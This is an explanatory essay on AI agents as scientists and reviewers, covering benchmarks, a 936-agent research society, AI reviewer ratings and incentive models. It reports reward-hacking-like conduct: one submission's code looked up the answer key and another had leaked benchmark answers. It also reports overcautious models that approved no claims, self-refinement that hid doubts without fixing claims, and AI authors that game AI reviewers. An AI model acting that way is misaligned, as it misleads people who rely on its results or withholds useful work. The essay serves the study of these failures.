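*Propose, Critique, Falsify* introduced a benchmark for systems in which some agents propose claims and others criticize and try to disprove them. The benchmark tested five models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgments of novelty. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and often answered "uncertain" instead of risking a mistake. In many conditions they approved no claims, which kept out false ones but made the models useless for finding true ones. It also meant that the false discovery rate could not be calculated.

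GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. It approved nearly every claim, and 75% of those it approved were false. Because it approved almost everything, this percentage is close to the share of false claims it received, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1. All five models had higher false discovery rates after repeatedly refining their own work, possibly because a model can remove whatever made a claim look doubtful without correcting the claim.

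#### A society of 936 agents

Machines review much better when they can run the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, mostly about small language models, sharing their code and data, and reviewing each other's work. One laboratory's agents also founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65.

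The journal's referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these mentioned the limitation. They did not raise it for 6 of the 16 sound papers and 5 of the 16 faulty ones. With a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, a reader learns almost nothing from such a review about whether a paper has the flaw.

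When the referees ran out of computing credit and stopped work, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found that all three made claims their code didn't support. One program had looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

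A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data.

| Referee's rating of the criticism | Criticisms run | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Rejecting every paper with a major criticism would therefore have been a mistake about half the time. But many wrong conclusions would have gone uncorrected if reviewers had ignored the minor criticisms. It makes sense to test every criticism when each test takes only a few minutes of computing.

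The agents were also reliable when they compared reported numbers with the files behind them, and their audits reproduced every claim they tested. They were much worse at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. One group of agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the result as a collapse in models' ability to improve themselves. Since about two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, a shared misreading could easily have gone unnoticed.

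#### High ratings from AI reviewers

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) emphasizes another result of the experiment. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with matching papers by people and rated the agents' work about 2 points higher for rigor on a 10-point scale and about 0.4 points lower for novelty. These ratings deserve little weight because the models read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging setups that the team checked in the same project failed a simple test with scrambled words.

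Comparing what the studies contain gives better evidence about novelty. In research on how models can keep learning without forgetting, 90% of the papers by people introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. But the papers by people had all been accepted at major conferences, so the comparison favors them.

Developers also use AI ratings to promote their systems. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI reviewers gave its system's papers higher average scores than papers accepted at two leading conferences. But in a test that Liu and colleagues cite, AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%. Nam and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by rerunning the code behind every reported number and checking that the code matched the method in the paper. The team works at Google and was auditing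 its own system, so it would be worth having an outsider repeat the audit.

#### Judging which research is worth doing

Reviewers can't settle some questions by running code. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers who supplied the labels discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs for which they reported strong confidence in the label. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

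Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model was barely distinguishable from guessing.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record what experts prefer, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. These scores give no reason to think that a model that disagrees with the experts is right, though it could be.

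Asking several models to review a finding may not help much. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models the goal and current results of recent machine-learning papers and asked them to choose between two possible next steps. The models often disagreed with the original researchers, and several models shared some preferences, including one for making a method larger or more general. If a panel of models unanimously calls a finding unimportant, the agreement may only reflect a shared taste.

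### Making agents try to refute their own claims

Fa and Culjak propose that agents should have to attack their own findings before anyone else reads them. An agent that reports a finding based on existing data would also have to suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to refute its conclusion. For example, it might look for signs that the patient groups it compared differed from the start. The paper would count as complete only when it included the best attempt to refute it. Journals would also require code that runs, so that reviewers could use their own agents to attack the main claim.

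The proposal relies on AI agents making it much easier to attempt a refutation. Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their own ideas, but a serious attempt could take weeks, and they had more to gain from writing the next paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no work from the author can attempt a refutation just as easily, so the author has little excuse for omitting one.

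Popper, a system Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, already does part of this. For each hypothesis, its agents find an implication that should be visible in the data if the hypothesis is true, test it, and then move on to another. The system converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a score that averages no more than 1 when there is no real effect. One common formula is 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value. It then combines the e-values, in the simplest case by multiplying them.

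Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.64 and 0.04. By that formula, the e-values are 5, 0.625 and 2.5, and their product is about 7.8. If there is no real effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. That makes 20 a natural threshold, and this hypothesis falls short of it. An agent that reported only the first test would have seemed to have strong evidence. With e-values, an agent can keep adding tests without raising the risk of a false positive above 1 in 20, as long as it counts every test and chooses each one before seeing its result.

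Fa and Culjak report that Popper judged hypotheses as well as bioinformaticians with doctoral training, in a fraction of the time. But Popper only analyzes existing databases, so it can mistake a real correlation for a cause. They want agents to design new experiments as well. The argument about cost is weaker for new experiments, because growing cells or recruiting patients still takes money and time. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to close this gap eventually.

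An agent attacking its own claim can choose easy tests. It may do this without intending to deceive, because it overlooks the same explanation when testing the claim as it did when making it. Someone else should therefore choose at least one of the tests, and the work record should show every test the agent ran.

### When authors adapt to reviewers

Machine review may become less effective once authors get used to it. A commenter on Woit's post describes an experiment in which a computer science conference offered authors feedback from a Gemini-based tool before submission. The authors liked it, and finding errors early is useful. Woit replied that when a tool only imitates referees' reports, an author can keep editing a paper until it passes the tool's review.

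Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what could happen next. Authors either aim for acceptance or do exploratory research whose reception is uncertain. Reviewers either rely on superficial signs of quality or check carefully. Each group gradually shifts toward whatever pays better. Let x be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are superficial. With numbers invented for illustration, the extra reward for each shortcut might be:

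author's gain from aiming for acceptance = −2 + 5y

reviewer's gain from superficial review = −3 + 5x

Authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than 60% of authors aim for acceptance, because those authors produce papers quickly and reviewers have more to read. Both shortcuts die out if both shares start below these thresholds, but take over if both start above them, even though everyone might prefer that they die out.

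This explains why a partial reform can fail. Suppose both shares are at 90% and a conference cuts superficial reviews to 50%. That is still above the 40% threshold, so authors carry on as before and reviewers soon return to their old habits. The effects of a temporary push that brought both shares below their thresholds would last, because careful review and exploratory work would then be worth the effort. Liu and colleagues suggest careful audits and rewards for good reviewing as ways to lower the shares. They present the model as a warning and have not measured where any real conference stands.

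The same thing could happen faster if a company trained an AI author and an AI reviewer against each other. The author would learn to avoid every objection the reviewer can raise, and the reviewer would learn to spot the author's latest tricks. Reviews might become more thorough and papers might score higher, but neither system would be trained on whether the findings were true. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that current AI reviewers already favor technical validity over novelty more than human experts do. Authors who adapted to such reviewers would write safer papers about less interesting questions.

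Adapting is harder when the reviewer runs the code or demands new data, since better wording doesn't change what a program outputs or how yeast grows. An editor could also hold back some data the author has never seen for the final test. The author could then improve its chances only by making claims that hold up on new data.
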